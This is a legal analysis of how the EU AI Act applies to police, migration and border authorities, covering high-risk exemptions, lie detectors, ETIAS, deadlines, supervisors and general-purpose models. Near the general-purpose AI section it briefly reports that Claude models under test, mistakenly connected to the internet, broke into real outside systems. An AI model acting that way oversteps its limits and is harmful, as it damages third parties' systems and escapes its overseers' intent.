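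The asylum authority has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign trained staff to oversee the program, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights. Before first use, it must also carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. The assessment describes how often the authority will use the program, which groups it may affect, what could go wrong, who will supervise it and how people can complain. Article 27 makes no exception for police or migration authorities.

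For most Annex III systems, Article 43 lets the provider decide whether its own system meets the requirements. Vavoula criticises the use of this self-check for migration systems, but it also applies to hiring software, so it is not a security exemption.

The rule is stricter for biometric systems, which need an assessment by an outside body unless the provider fully applies official European standards and chooses to check itself. The European Commission leaves out this exception when it writes that biometric systems at borders need an outside assessment. Most of the standards are not ready yet, so in practice providers cannot avoid the outside check until they are. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority does the assessment rather than a commercial certifier.

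### The way out of the high-risk class

Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide for itself that a system on the list is not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The provider must record its reasons and register the system. Parliament had wanted providers to notify an authority of their reasons.

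Providers can never use this route for systems that profile people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. A program that gives each traveller a risk score profiles people, so its provider cannot declare it harmless.

Writing on Verfassungsblog, Vavoula expects providers to treat most AI in migration as low-risk. The Commission's later draft makes this less likely for the systems that matter most. It interprets the conditions for low-risk treatment narrowly and excludes any system that labels evidence as more or less useful, assesses credibility or recommends a next step. It also treats connected parts as one system, so a harmless translation tool built into an assistant that steers asylum decisions would be part of a high-risk system.

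Several stand-alone tools still qualify. The Commission's examples include programs that transcribe or translate asylum interviews, write neutral summaries of them, or search a person's phone for every trace of her route. A mistranslated date could decide a case by making an honest asylum seeker appear to contradict herself, and an official who doesn't speak her language may not notice the error. Yet the Commission assumes that such tools don't influence the outcome, and the Act would not require the provider to test the translation for accuracy.

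Providers of hiring and education software can also use Article 6(3), so if it is a weakness, it is a general weakness of the Act and not evidence of special treatment for security.

### Which duties are lighter, and for whom

The real relaxations are scattered through the Act. Most of them favour the police, and migration authorities get fewer than the critics' general descriptions suggest:

| Duty | Police | Migration authorities |
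|---|---|---|
| Two people confirm a remote biometric match (Article 14(5)) | Can skip it if a law considers it disproportionate | Same as police |
| Report serious incidents (Article 26(5)) | May withhold sensitive operational data | Full duty |
| Tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system (Article 26(11)) | Police data protection rules apply instead | Full duty |
| Complete the conformity assessment before use (Article 46) | In an emergency, may start and ask permission afterwards | Must get permission to start early |
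| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | Does not apply to systems authorised by law to fight crime | Full duty |
| Tell people about emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | Does not apply where a law permits it to fight crime | Full duty |
| Explain a decision on request (Article 86) | EU or national law may restrict it | Same as police |

The two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to pick a face out of a crowd, so relaxing it does not affect lie detectors or risk scores.

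Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow an agency to use a system before it has passed the required checks, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect health, the environment or important infrastructure. In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can start without permission and request it during or after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. For example, officers hunting a kidnapper might arrest someone based on a new, uncertified voice recognition program, then be refused permission and have to delete the result that led to the arrest.

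When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Council defended this emergency procedure as necessary to preserve the police's ability to use AI in vital work. The defence is fair up to a point, because Article 46 delays the formal assessment but lets an authority grant permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's technical requirements.

The duties to inform people matter more in daily practice. Data protection law for the police lets countries delay or withhold information to protect an investigation. This is sensible when a suspect is under surveillance, but harder to justify when a traveller is being interviewed. She already knows that an officer is questioning her, so the only fact withheld is that software is assessing her face.

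On paper, a migration authority must tell a traveller when it uses lie-detection software on her. But border guards in many countries belong to the police, and the European Commission's draft would classify a border lie detector under the police heading when a law enforcement authority uses it. Elsewhere, the draft applies that heading to an agency with mixed powers only when the agency is working on crime. Even then, border police could often describe an ordinary interview as crime prevention, because people smuggling and the use of forged passports are crimes. The traveller might then not be told about the software.

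Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision based on its output if the decision has legal effects or similarly serious consequences for her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The restriction in the table is open-ended, since any national law that complies with EU law can limit the right.

Many visa applicants may also have no right to an explanation because of where they live. Article 2 applies the Act to affected persons "located in the Union", and most visa applicants are not. Someone refused a visa in Lagos could argue that the duty to explain falls on the consulate's government, which is in the EU. No court has settled the point, but if applicants abroad are excluded, the people with the least access to European courts would also lack this right.

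### Do the ETIAS screening rules count as AI?

These duties apply only to AI systems. Under Article 3 of the Act, software qualifies only if it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations.

On a narrow reading, the ETIAS screening rules are ordinary software rather than AI, because they only compare a form with fixed risk indicators. The Act's preamble excludes from the definition of AI any system that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude basic data processing, such as a database that filters records by set criteria, and ETIAS does little more than that when it checks whether an applicant is, for example, a Brazilian waiter in his twenties.

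A broader reading takes into account where the indicators come from. In one example from the European Commission's draft, an AI system analyses past overstays by route and season, and a simple rule engine applies the resulting indicators to named travellers. The Commission considers the combination high-risk, even though the first program produces only statistics and the second isn't AI. ETIAS would look much like this example if eu-LISA used AI to search old data for the traits of risky travellers, a possibility its 2022 report discussed.

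Frontex could object that in ETIAS people specify the risks and write the indicators, so the AI's findings are only one source of evidence for a rule that people write. It is unclear whether this makes the AI analysis separate from the screening. The draft treats a component as separate only if it does not feed results into the examination of individual cases, and indicators drawn from AI analysis arguably do. But if analysts find the patterns with ordinary statistics, the combination contains no AI, and the screening rules would fall outside the Act on either reading.

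The draft also lists as high-risk an AI system that uses "screening rules", the term used for ETIAS, to flag people during travel authorisation. This shows that its drafters had ETIAS in mind, but it doesn't settle whether the ETIAS software is AI, because the example applies only if it is. If so, the software can't be exempted from high-risk status under Article 6(3), because the ETIAS regulation describes the screening rules as an algorithm for profiling.

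A traveller wrongly flagged by a crude rule is no better off because people wrote the rule. She may find it easier to challenge, at least if a judge can see it, because a fixed rule is far easier to examine than a trained model. The gap concerns only simple software. A large language model that assessed travel applications would be an AI system on any reading of the Act, so agencies would bring more of their screening under the Act if they replaced their fixed rules with one.

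### A lie detector from purchase to use

A company developing a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's for a border agency today could do most of the research without applying the Act. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a product goes on the market (text from Osborne Clarke), but it does not exclude tests in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, a pilot with travellers at a real crossing would normally need their informed consent and a plan approved by the market surveillance authority. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test does not harm the people involved.

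The agency would need a separate law allowing it to use the detector. The company could not avoid the high-risk duties by calling the score a mere aid for the guard. The AI Act Service Desk gives almost the same product as an example. Under the Commission's draft, that product does not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption because its score influences how the officer examines the traveller.

The rules on data would probably have caused iBorderCtrl's developers the most trouble. Their 32 volunteers, mostly white Europeans, could hardly be called representative of travellers from outside the EU. Article 10 would also have made the developers record what they assumed their data measured, including the assumption that people who lie about a suitcase in a laboratory move their faces in the same way as people who lie at a border. A reviewer could then question that assumption, but the Act doesn't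 require the developers to prove it.

Article 9 would have required the developers to test against thresholds set in advance, but they planned to adjust theirs after the first pilots. They would also have had to tell the agency the detector's accuracy and any known circumstances that might affect it.

Because the detector analyses faces, it counts as biometric, and the market surveillance authority would have to assess it until the European standards are ready. This outside check is the most likely way for the Act to expose the weak evidence, because an official who read the test reports would see how few people the accuracy figure of about 75% was based on. A company selling a detector for written answers could avoid this check, because text is not biometric data, and approve its own product after an equally poor test.

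Even an outside assessor might approve the detector. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the assessor could consider 75% appropriate for a tool that only suggests further questions. The Act also does not expressly require the company to estimate how many flags would be wrong among real travellers, so the instructions could give the accuracy figure without mentioning that most flags would probably fall on honest people. A careful company would treat false accusations as a risk under Article 9 and make that estimate, but if the company did not, the agency would have to ask for it.

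The agency's impact assessment would probably miss the problem because it would rely on the company's information. The duty to monitor the detector in use could reveal more, but the agency would learn how often the detector is wrong only if guards followed up the flags and recorded what they found. Nobody followed up the flag on The Intercept's reporter.

If a migration authority ran the detector, a traveller in her position would at least learn that software was analysing her face. She would have no right under the AI Act to see her score, and she probably could not demand an explanation under Article 86 either, because the guards let her cross the border. She would still have to use data protection law to find out that the system had classified her as deceptive.

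## When do these rules take effect, and who can check that they are kept?

A border agency that bought an AI lie detector today would not yet have to meet any of the AI Act's high-risk duties. Those duties start in December 2027, and many older systems have until 2030 to comply. The Act's original bans have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council changed several dates. Together with the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, it gives this timetable:

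| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, confidentiality rules, and the deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Every rule without a date of its own, including the duty to tell people about emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
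| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including police and migration systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's rules for AI components of large-scale IT systems, if in service before 2 August 2027 |

Lawmakers postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, so some rules that matter at borders took effect in August 2026. One is the duty to tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. A migration authority that uses a face-reading lie detector should therefore already have to inform travellers.

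A government could dispute this for existing systems. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to older high-risk systems only if their design later changes significantly. A literal reading would postpone the duty to inform travellers along with the high-risk duties.

The duty to register high-risk systems has also formally applied since August 2026. But the article that defines a high-risk system does not apply until December 2027, so there is arguably nothing to register before then.

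### Why lawmakers postponed the duties

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council say they delayed them by sixteen months mainly because the technical standards and official guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the duties. Lawmakers feared that companies would face much higher costs if they had to comply before these were in place.

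The point about standards is reasonable, because a company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding duty. Without a standard, the company has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate", and the authority may disagree.

Governments had until August 2025 to name the authorities, and many missed the deadline. The same governments then approved a delay through the Council, which they justified partly by the missed deadline.

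Neither reason applies equally to every duty. A border agency can record which travellers a risk score will affect, and assign trained staff to oversee it, without a technical standard. Lawmakers could therefore have let some of the deployers' duties start on time, although deployers rely on instructions and test results that the provider doesn't have to supply until its own duties begin.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only give Brussels more time. That description fits the delay itself, since a company that found the duties too heavy in 2026 will face mostly the same ones in 2027.

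### Systems already in use

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. On this point, the Act is stricter with police and border authorities than with most companies. A private employer could keep using an old, unchanged hiring program indefinitely, while a police force would have to make sure its old risk-scoring program complied by the 2030 deadline.

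According to the amendment's preamble, the date depends on when the provider first supplied that type and model, not on when each customer bought it. For example, a company that first sells a risk-scoring program to one police force in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies to other forces without meeting the high-risk duties. The forces would have until August 2030 to comply.

The rule saves companies from certifying the same product twice, but it gives them a reason to leave a flawed program unchanged. If the company significantly changed the program's design in 2028 to reduce false positives, the high-risk duties would apply at once.

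The EU's own databases have a separate grace period. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* lists the systems for police alerts, visas, asylum seekers' fingerprints, border crossings, ETIAS and the criminal records of non-EU nationals, along with the rules that link them. It does not include PNR checks or national visa tools, such as the Dutch one.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, AI components of these databases that are in service before August 2027 get only five months longer to comply than the systems of other public authorities. A more valuable advantage is that the paragraph on the databases has no provision on significant changes. eu-LISA could apparently rework a component in 2028 and still wait until the end of 2030 to comply, whereas a police force that did the same with its own program would have to comply immediately. A court might limit this by treating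 a thoroughly reworked component as a new AI system that entered service after the cut-off.

In the meantime, the Act's bans still apply to the databases, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it evaluates each database or changes the law behind it.

### Would a late launch cost ETIAS its grace period?

ETIAS still has no launch date. If it contains AI, which is itself uncertain, its deadline depends on when the AI component enters service:

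| Component enters service | It must comply by |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Probably 2 August 2030 |
| From 2 December 2027 | Its first day in service |

The middle row exists because lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties but did not change the cut-off for the databases. The cut-off came a year after the duties started in the original Act, but now comes four months before they start.

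A component that enters service during those four months is too late for the databases' grace period. It may still qualify for the general one in Article 111(2), which covers systems "other than the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If that exclusion covers only components that met the cut-off, a late component has until August 2030 to comply. If it covers every AI component of the databases, a late component must comply from 2 December 2027. The first reading seems more natural, because paragraph 1 describes the components partly by their date, but no court has decided the question.

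A system launched after 2 August 2027 might still meet the cut-off. The cut-off depends on when a provider places a component on the market or puts it into service, and the Act defines putting into service as supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" for its intended purpose. The ETIAS screening software is meant to screen real applications, so a trial with invented applicants should not count. But the definition depends on supply, which can come before first use. If eu-LISA handed the finished software to Frontex in July 2027 for a launch in September, it could argue that it had met the cut-off. The argument would be much weaker if the software still needed months of repairs.

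The argument for an earlier date is stronger for tools that help write the risk indicators, because Frontex needs the indicators before the first traveller applies. If analysts use AI to search old border data for the traits of people who overstay, they will be using it for its intended purpose before the launch. Such a tool could meet the cut-off even if the screening software missed it.

Lawyers could also argue that a private contractor places the software on the market when delivering it to eu-LISA. This argument is less convincing, because an agency that has a system developed for use under its own name is probably the provider itself. The delivery would then be only a step in development.

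If ETIAS launched after 2 August 2027, its screening software would therefore probably lose the extension to December 2030, but tools already in use might keep it. Losing the extension would have little effect if ETIAS launched before December 2027. It would matter far more if the launch came later, because the AI components would have to be tested, documented and registered before the first traveller used them.

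### Who supervises police and border systems

An interior ministry may not supervise its own police systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires each country to give the job to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions under EU data protection law for the police. Under those conditions, the supervisor must take instructions from no one and have its own staff and budget.

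The rule covers the police and migration systems in Annex III, and biometric systems that authorities use for policing or border management. Governments have more freedom in choosing a supervisor for hiring software. The rule partly answers the worry that national supervisors would be too close to the police, though formal independence doesn't guarantee that a supervisor has enough money or technical skill.

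The EDPS supervises EU bodies, including Frontex, eu-LISA and the police agency Europol, which Statewatch describes as adopting machine learning and upgraded facial recognition.

Supervision of ETIAS would therefore be split. If a Brazilian's application triggered a hit and Portugal refused it, the Portuguese supervisor would oversee how Portuguese officials used the system, and the EDPS would oversee Frontex, which wrote the risk indicator. If the Portuguese supervisor noticed that officials were refusing an unusual number of young Brazilians, it could not order Frontex to change the indicator, but it could pass its findings to the EDPS.

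Under Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissioners, can also obtain documents about AI systems if they need them for their work. Since the amendment, they have to ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the provider or deployer if it doesn't already have them. The European Parliament and Council say this change is meant to reinforce cooperation. The rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask an agency directly.

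The change could help a small equality body that has never dealt with a software company. It could also slow an investigation, because the authority must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Only national bodies have this right, so it does not extend to the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights.

Anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but travellers can hardly complain about a risk score they don't know they have.

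### Have governments named their supervisors?

Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities the Act requires. A count by artificialintelligenceact.eu, last updated on 17 June 2026, found that nine of the 27 member states had named both a market surveillance authority and an authority to approve the bodies that certify AI systems. Twelve had named one or had made announcements or proposals, and six had named neither.

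An April 2026 version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists a national contact point for only eight countries and marks three of those choices as not yet final.

By September the situation looked better. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act*, Cabas Arráiz (2026) mapped 72 bodies with duties under the Act in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Cabas Arráiz named only one member state, Bulgaria, as still lacking a defined structure.

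Cabas Arráiz included bodies that the Commission had not yet listed, so these figures don't show that 26 countries had completed their appointments. By autumn 2026, most governments had apparently chosen who would enforce the Act, but it is uncertain how many had finished the formal steps. A country can also have a market surveillance authority for hiring software without having decided who will supervise its police. If a government misses the deadline, the Commission may take it to court after a formal procedure.

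### What a supervisor can see

A supervisor with enough staff would have strong powers. The provider of a high-risk system must give the supervisor full access to the documentation and to the data used to train and test the system. The supervisor can also demand the source code if other tests have not been enough and it needs the code to judge whether the system complies. If iBorderCtrl's lie detector came on the market under these rules, the supervisor could read the analysis of false positives that the courts allowed the EU to withhold from Patrick Breyer.

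Supervisors face tighter limits when checking systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities build themselves. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the technical documentation to stay on the authority's premises and allows only supervisory staff with a security clearance to read it. The authority must show them the documentation or give them a copy immediately when they ask.

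The rule allows copies, so it is less restrictive than it first appears. But if a small supervisor's only machine learning specialist has no clearance, she can't read the file, and the wording also seems to exclude an outside expert from a university. The rule doesn't apply when a private company is the provider, so an agency that builds its own tools keeps more control over who examines them than one that buys them.

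Supervisors in different countries may also find it hard to share what they find. Suppose the Dutch supervisor discovers that a program used by both Dutch and Belgian police often flags the wrong people. It can warn its Belgian counterpart, but it can't share sensitive operational data, such as details from open investigations, even if those are the best evidence of the errors. If publishing the information the two supervisors exchange would endanger security, they must first consult the police force that uses the program. The force can argue against publication but can't veto it.

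### What is missing from the register

The public will be able to look up hiring programs in the EU's register, but not programs that score travellers, which will be listed in a closed section. According to the European Commission's official text, the national authorities with access to that section are those that supervise police and migration systems.

The shortened entries there list the provider, the system and its purpose, but leave out the description of how the system works and the instructions for use. If someone tests a system on real travellers before release, the entry also leaves out the summary of the test plan.

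Even a supervisor with access to the closed section would learn little about systems that providers have declared not to be high-risk. The provider of a hiring program has to state publicly which of the Act's conditions justifies that declaration, but the entry for a police or migration program omits this even in the closed section. The supervisor can ask for the provider's written reasons, but first it has to suspect that something is wrong.

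Equality bodies can't see the closed section either. They can request documents about a system they know of, but they may not know what to ask for.

The text also doesn't clearly give the EDPS access, because it refers to the national authorities in Article 74(8), while the EDPS appears in Article 74(9). This is probably a drafting slip, since under another provision, references to national supervisors mean the EDPS when an EU body uses the system. Without that substitution, the EDPS could not read the entries of Frontex, which it supervises.

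Governments can easily defend keeping details secret, such as the travel patterns a program looks for. But smugglers would probably gain little from an entry stating only that a country's border police use software to score travellers, and people questioned by a face-reading lie detector usually know it is being used. A public list of systems' names and purposes would give journalists and courts a starting point for inquiries without revealing how any system works.

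### Fines and reprimands under data protection law

Because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, the best evidence of how supervisors treat border authorities comes from data protection law. In April 2024, Greece's data protection authority fined the migration ministry €175,000 over two systems, Centaur and Hyperion, in refugee camps on the Aegean islands. Centaur monitors the camps with cameras and software that analyses movement. Hyperion controls entry and exit with fingerprints and identity cards.

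The authority began its investigation in 2022, after three civil society groups and Niovi Vavoula asked it to examine the systems. It found that the ministry had not properly assessed the risks to people's data and had not cooperated fully with the investigation. It ordered the ministry to correct the problems within three months.

Data protection law applied to a security system run by a migration authority, and the ministry was fined. But the decision took about two years, and residents had to live with the systems in the meantime. The AI Act's impact assessment would have to cover much of what the ministry had failed to assess, but it would improve on the existing duty only if a supervisor checked it before people moved in.

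The EDPS has taken action against Frontex, though not over AI. Frontex officers interview people who have recently crossed the border and ask who helped them. Frontex routinely passed information from these interviews about suspected smugglers to Europol, without checking in each case whether Europol needed it. The EDPS examined the practice in a 2022 audit and criticised it in May 2023. Frontex stopped within days, and the EDPS reprimanded it in January 2025.

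The supervisor found the problem through its own audit and Frontex changed its behaviour, so the case is encouraging in that respect. But the punishment was mild and came more than a year after the practice had ended. Europol's files may already have included people whom an interviewee had wrongly described as smugglers. The AI Act will also allow the EDPS to fine EU bodies, with a maximum of €1.5 million for using a banned system.

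### Facial recognition at Hungary's Pride marches

Hungary was an early test of the AI Act's bans. In March 2025, its parliament prohibited Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Proton, a Swiss software company, reports in a guide to the Act that civil liberties groups challenged the Hungarian law as a direct violation of Article 5.

If the police searched for faces live, the groups were almost certainly right, because the exception for suspects covers only serious crimes and attending a banned march is a petty offence. The police could reply that they only compared photographs with a database afterwards. The Act treats a search after a short delay as live, to prevent evasion, but it doesn't ban one carried out days later. Such a search would be a high-risk use that requires approval, but the rules requiring it have been postponed until December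 2027, so they would not have applied in this case.

The ban on Pride largely failed. A very large crowd marched in Budapest in June 2025, and the police announced that they would not fine participants. According to Proton, the EU's top court ruled in April 2026 that Hungary had violated LGBTQ people's fundamental rights, and prosecutors dropped charges against Pride organisers. The ruling appears to concern an earlier Hungarian law that the Commission challenged before the AI Act existed, so it probably did not settle whether the police's use of facial recognition was legal.

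Hungary's new government has begun to dismantle the older laws. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) calls this an important but unfinished step, and Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) reports a further vote in October. Legalising Pride would remove the reason to identify the marchers, but if the police kept the power to use facial recognition for petty offences, they could use it at other demonstrations.

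The AI Act's supervisors had no visible part in this outcome. The European Commission's April 2026 list gave no contact point for Hungary, more than a year after the bans took effect. A rule that already applied was not enforced, so an exemption can't fully explain the outcome. But the police's best defence, that they searched only afterwards, depends on the distinction between banned and high-risk uses.

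### How users assess their own systems

Supervisors will see only a fraction of the systems in use, so providers and deployers need to be able to judge many of the risks themselves. For a study published in December 2025, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop or use AI in asylum, policing, hiring, education and public benefits. Many considered data protection, and some considered discrimination, but they often had little idea how to assess the effects on other rights. They also relied heavily on human oversight to catch mistakes.

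The interviews can show what kinds of risk people miss, but not how often they miss them. People outside the police and asylum authorities missed risks too, which suggests that the problem comes from inexperience with such assessments more than from any security exemption. It could still do more damage in asylum cases than in hiring. An authority might store recordings of asylum interviews securely and check that its software works equally well for men and women, yet never ask what happens when the software marks a true account of torture as implausible.

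## What do the EU rules cover when police or border authorities use general-purpose AI?

A police force can use a large language model to summarise case files, search records, translate interviews and draft refusal letters, whereas a lie detector program has only one purpose. The model can also work as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself, such as looking up an applicant in several databases and then filling in a form.

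The AI Act is harder to apply to general-purpose AI because whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The company that makes a lie detector decides what it is for, whereas the user decides what to do with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. The user may also change that purpose from one task to the next.

Agents can also do serious damage that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A visa office would not ask a model to hack anything, but an agent that can change records could do harm that a summarising tool can't. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports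 that by late November 2026 the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### The duties of model developers

Article 53 of the Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document how it trained and tested the model, and to give the documentation to the AI Office on request. The company must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless the model is among the most capable.

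Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models released before August 2025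 have until August 2027 to comply.

The duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer because a border agency that rents access to a model can't see the training data or repeat most of the tests. The Act relaxes several duties for police and migration authorities, but it doesn't do so in the chapter on these models, so the developer's duties are the same whoever its customers are.

The developer's tests don't measure whether a model is good enough for a particular job. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. A model could pass tests for all of these and still leave out the sentence in an Eritrean woman's asylum interview that explains why she fled. It would be up to whoever builds or uses the asylum AI system to check for such omissions, and the high-risk duties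 that might require them to do so start only in December 2027.

### Who supervises a system built on a model

The Commission alone supervises the models themselves, through the AI Office. Under the amended Article 75(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office also has sole charge of most systems built on these models if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. If another company builds a system on OpenAI's model, a national authority normally supervises that system.

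The AI Office has sole authority to supervise the provider, but it has that authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or part of the same group. If OpenAI sold a police force a finished program that assessed witness statements, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and the national authority would supervise the police. If the customer were Frontex, the EDPS would supervise the agency's use of the program, because the European Parliament and Council left EU bodies under the EDPS.

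This split could delay corrections. If the Dutch supervisor found that the program confused people with similar Arabic names, it could act against the police but could not order OpenAI to fix the program. It could ask the AI Office to step in, and the Office would have four months to say whether it would. If the Office then needed access to police data, the national authority would have to assist it.

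Data protection authorities often supervise police systems and wanted a clear role alongside the AI Office, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The European Parliament proposed that the AI Office coordinate closely with them on personal data. The negotiators' working table of 8 May 2026, in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows that they dropped this proposal. The Act still requires the authorities that apply it to cooperate with the AI Office.

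### The puzzling reference to Article 74(6)

Article 75(1) excludes some systems from the AI Office's supervision, including those that police forces, border agencies or financial institutions provide themselves, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". The cross-reference is odd because Article 74(6), in the European Commission's consolidated text, concerns only financial institutions, while the rule for police and border systems is in Article 74(8).

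Read literally, the condition applies to all three groups. The exception would then never cover police systems, because none of them fall under Article 74(6). If a police force built a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise it. But the condition may apply only to financial institutions, in which case national authorities would still supervise every system that police and border authorities provide.

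The history of the text strongly favours limiting the condition to financial institutions. The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (March 2026) lists law enforcement and border management among the cases in which "national authorities remain competent". In the negotiators' table, the Council's draft attached a condition about financial services law to financial institutions alone. The negotiators then replaced that condition with the reference to Article 74(6). The Slovenian regulator AKOS also connects the reference to financial institutions. A court would probably agree, since the literal reading would make the mention of the police pointless.

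Apart from systems built into very large online platforms, the exception affects only authorities that have developed their own general-purpose model, which few could afford to do. This is because the exception concerns only systems that an authority provides itself, and the AI Office has sole charge only when the model and the system have the same provider.

On the wording of the Act, the exception covers only systems "provided by" the authorities themselves, so OpenAI stays under the AI Office when it develops a program and sells it to the police. Article 74(8) seems to put the same program under a national authority, but the word "exclusively" in Article 75(1) probably settles the conflict in the AI Office's favour. Some summaries make the exception sound broader. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes it as covering systems "used for" law enforcement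 and border management.

### Four cases

The table gives the likely position once the high-risk duties apply.

| Case | Who has the provider's duties for the system | Who supervises the authority's use | Who supervises the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer asks a commercial chatbot to judge a traveller's story | Probably the agency | National authority | AI Office |
| A contractor builds an asylum file summariser on another company's model | The contractor | National authority | AI Office |
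| An agency adapts an open-weight model to draft visa decisions | The agency | National authority | AI Office |
| A company supplies a model only to an intelligence service | Nobody | Nobody under the Act | Unclear |

If a border guard pastes her interview notes into a chatbot and asks whether the traveller's story is plausible, she is using a general product for a high-risk purpose. The AI Act would require almost nothing if she only asked the chatbot to correct her spelling. DLA Piper reads the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a user who puts a general product to high-risk use may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Those duties would presumably fall on the agency rather than the guard, so the agency would have to test and document the chatbot as if it had built it.

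The agency would need the company's help to meet its duties. Article 25 requires the company, as the original provider, to share documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. But the company doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and a cautious company will say so in its terms. The agency would then have duties it could not meet, and the sensible response would be to forbid such use.

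If the guard did it anyway, it is unclear whether the agency would be responsible, because the agency might not count as using the chatbot under its own authority. A supervisor might never find out, since there may be no purchase or register entry. Supervisors who suspect that the chatbot itself breaks the rules must work with the AI Office. The paragraph that requires this, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, covers general-purpose systems that can be used for a high-risk purpose.

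The duties of a contractor that builds a summariser depend on whether the program writes only neutral summaries, which the Commission's draft treats as low-risk, or also assesses credibility. A language model can easily do both. If caseworkers can type their own questions, one of them may ask whether the applicant contradicted herself, and the summariser is then assessing credibility without any change to the software.

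If the system is high-risk, the contractor and the model company must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the model company will provide. A small contractor may have to accept whatever a large model company offers. The supervisor can demand the data used to develop the system, but the contractor won't have the model's training data. Under Article 75(3), if the supervisor tries and fails to get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

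If the asylum office bought the same summariser from the model company instead, the AI Office would supervise the provider, even though the summaries would pose the same risk to applicants.

**An agency adapts an open-weight model.** The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers. This could suit a visa office that doesn't want to send personal data to a company. Suppose the office trains such a model on thousands of old decisions and has it draft new ones. The office is then both provider and deployer of a high-risk system, and because the system isn't biometric, the office can approve it itself. The office would have to check the old decisions for bias, because a model trained on unfair refusals will probably write more of them.

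The amended Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the office and the model's supplier, even if the model is open-source. It is hard to see how this would work when the office has downloaded the model from a developer that has never heard of the office. The developer also can't see how the office uses the model, or withdraw the copy if it finds a fault.

Under the Commission's guidance, the office becomes a model provider roughly when its adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so ordinary adaptation doesn't make it one. Above that threshold, the model and the system would have the same provider. If the office also counted as a border management authority, who supervises the system would depend on what the reference to Article 74(6) means.

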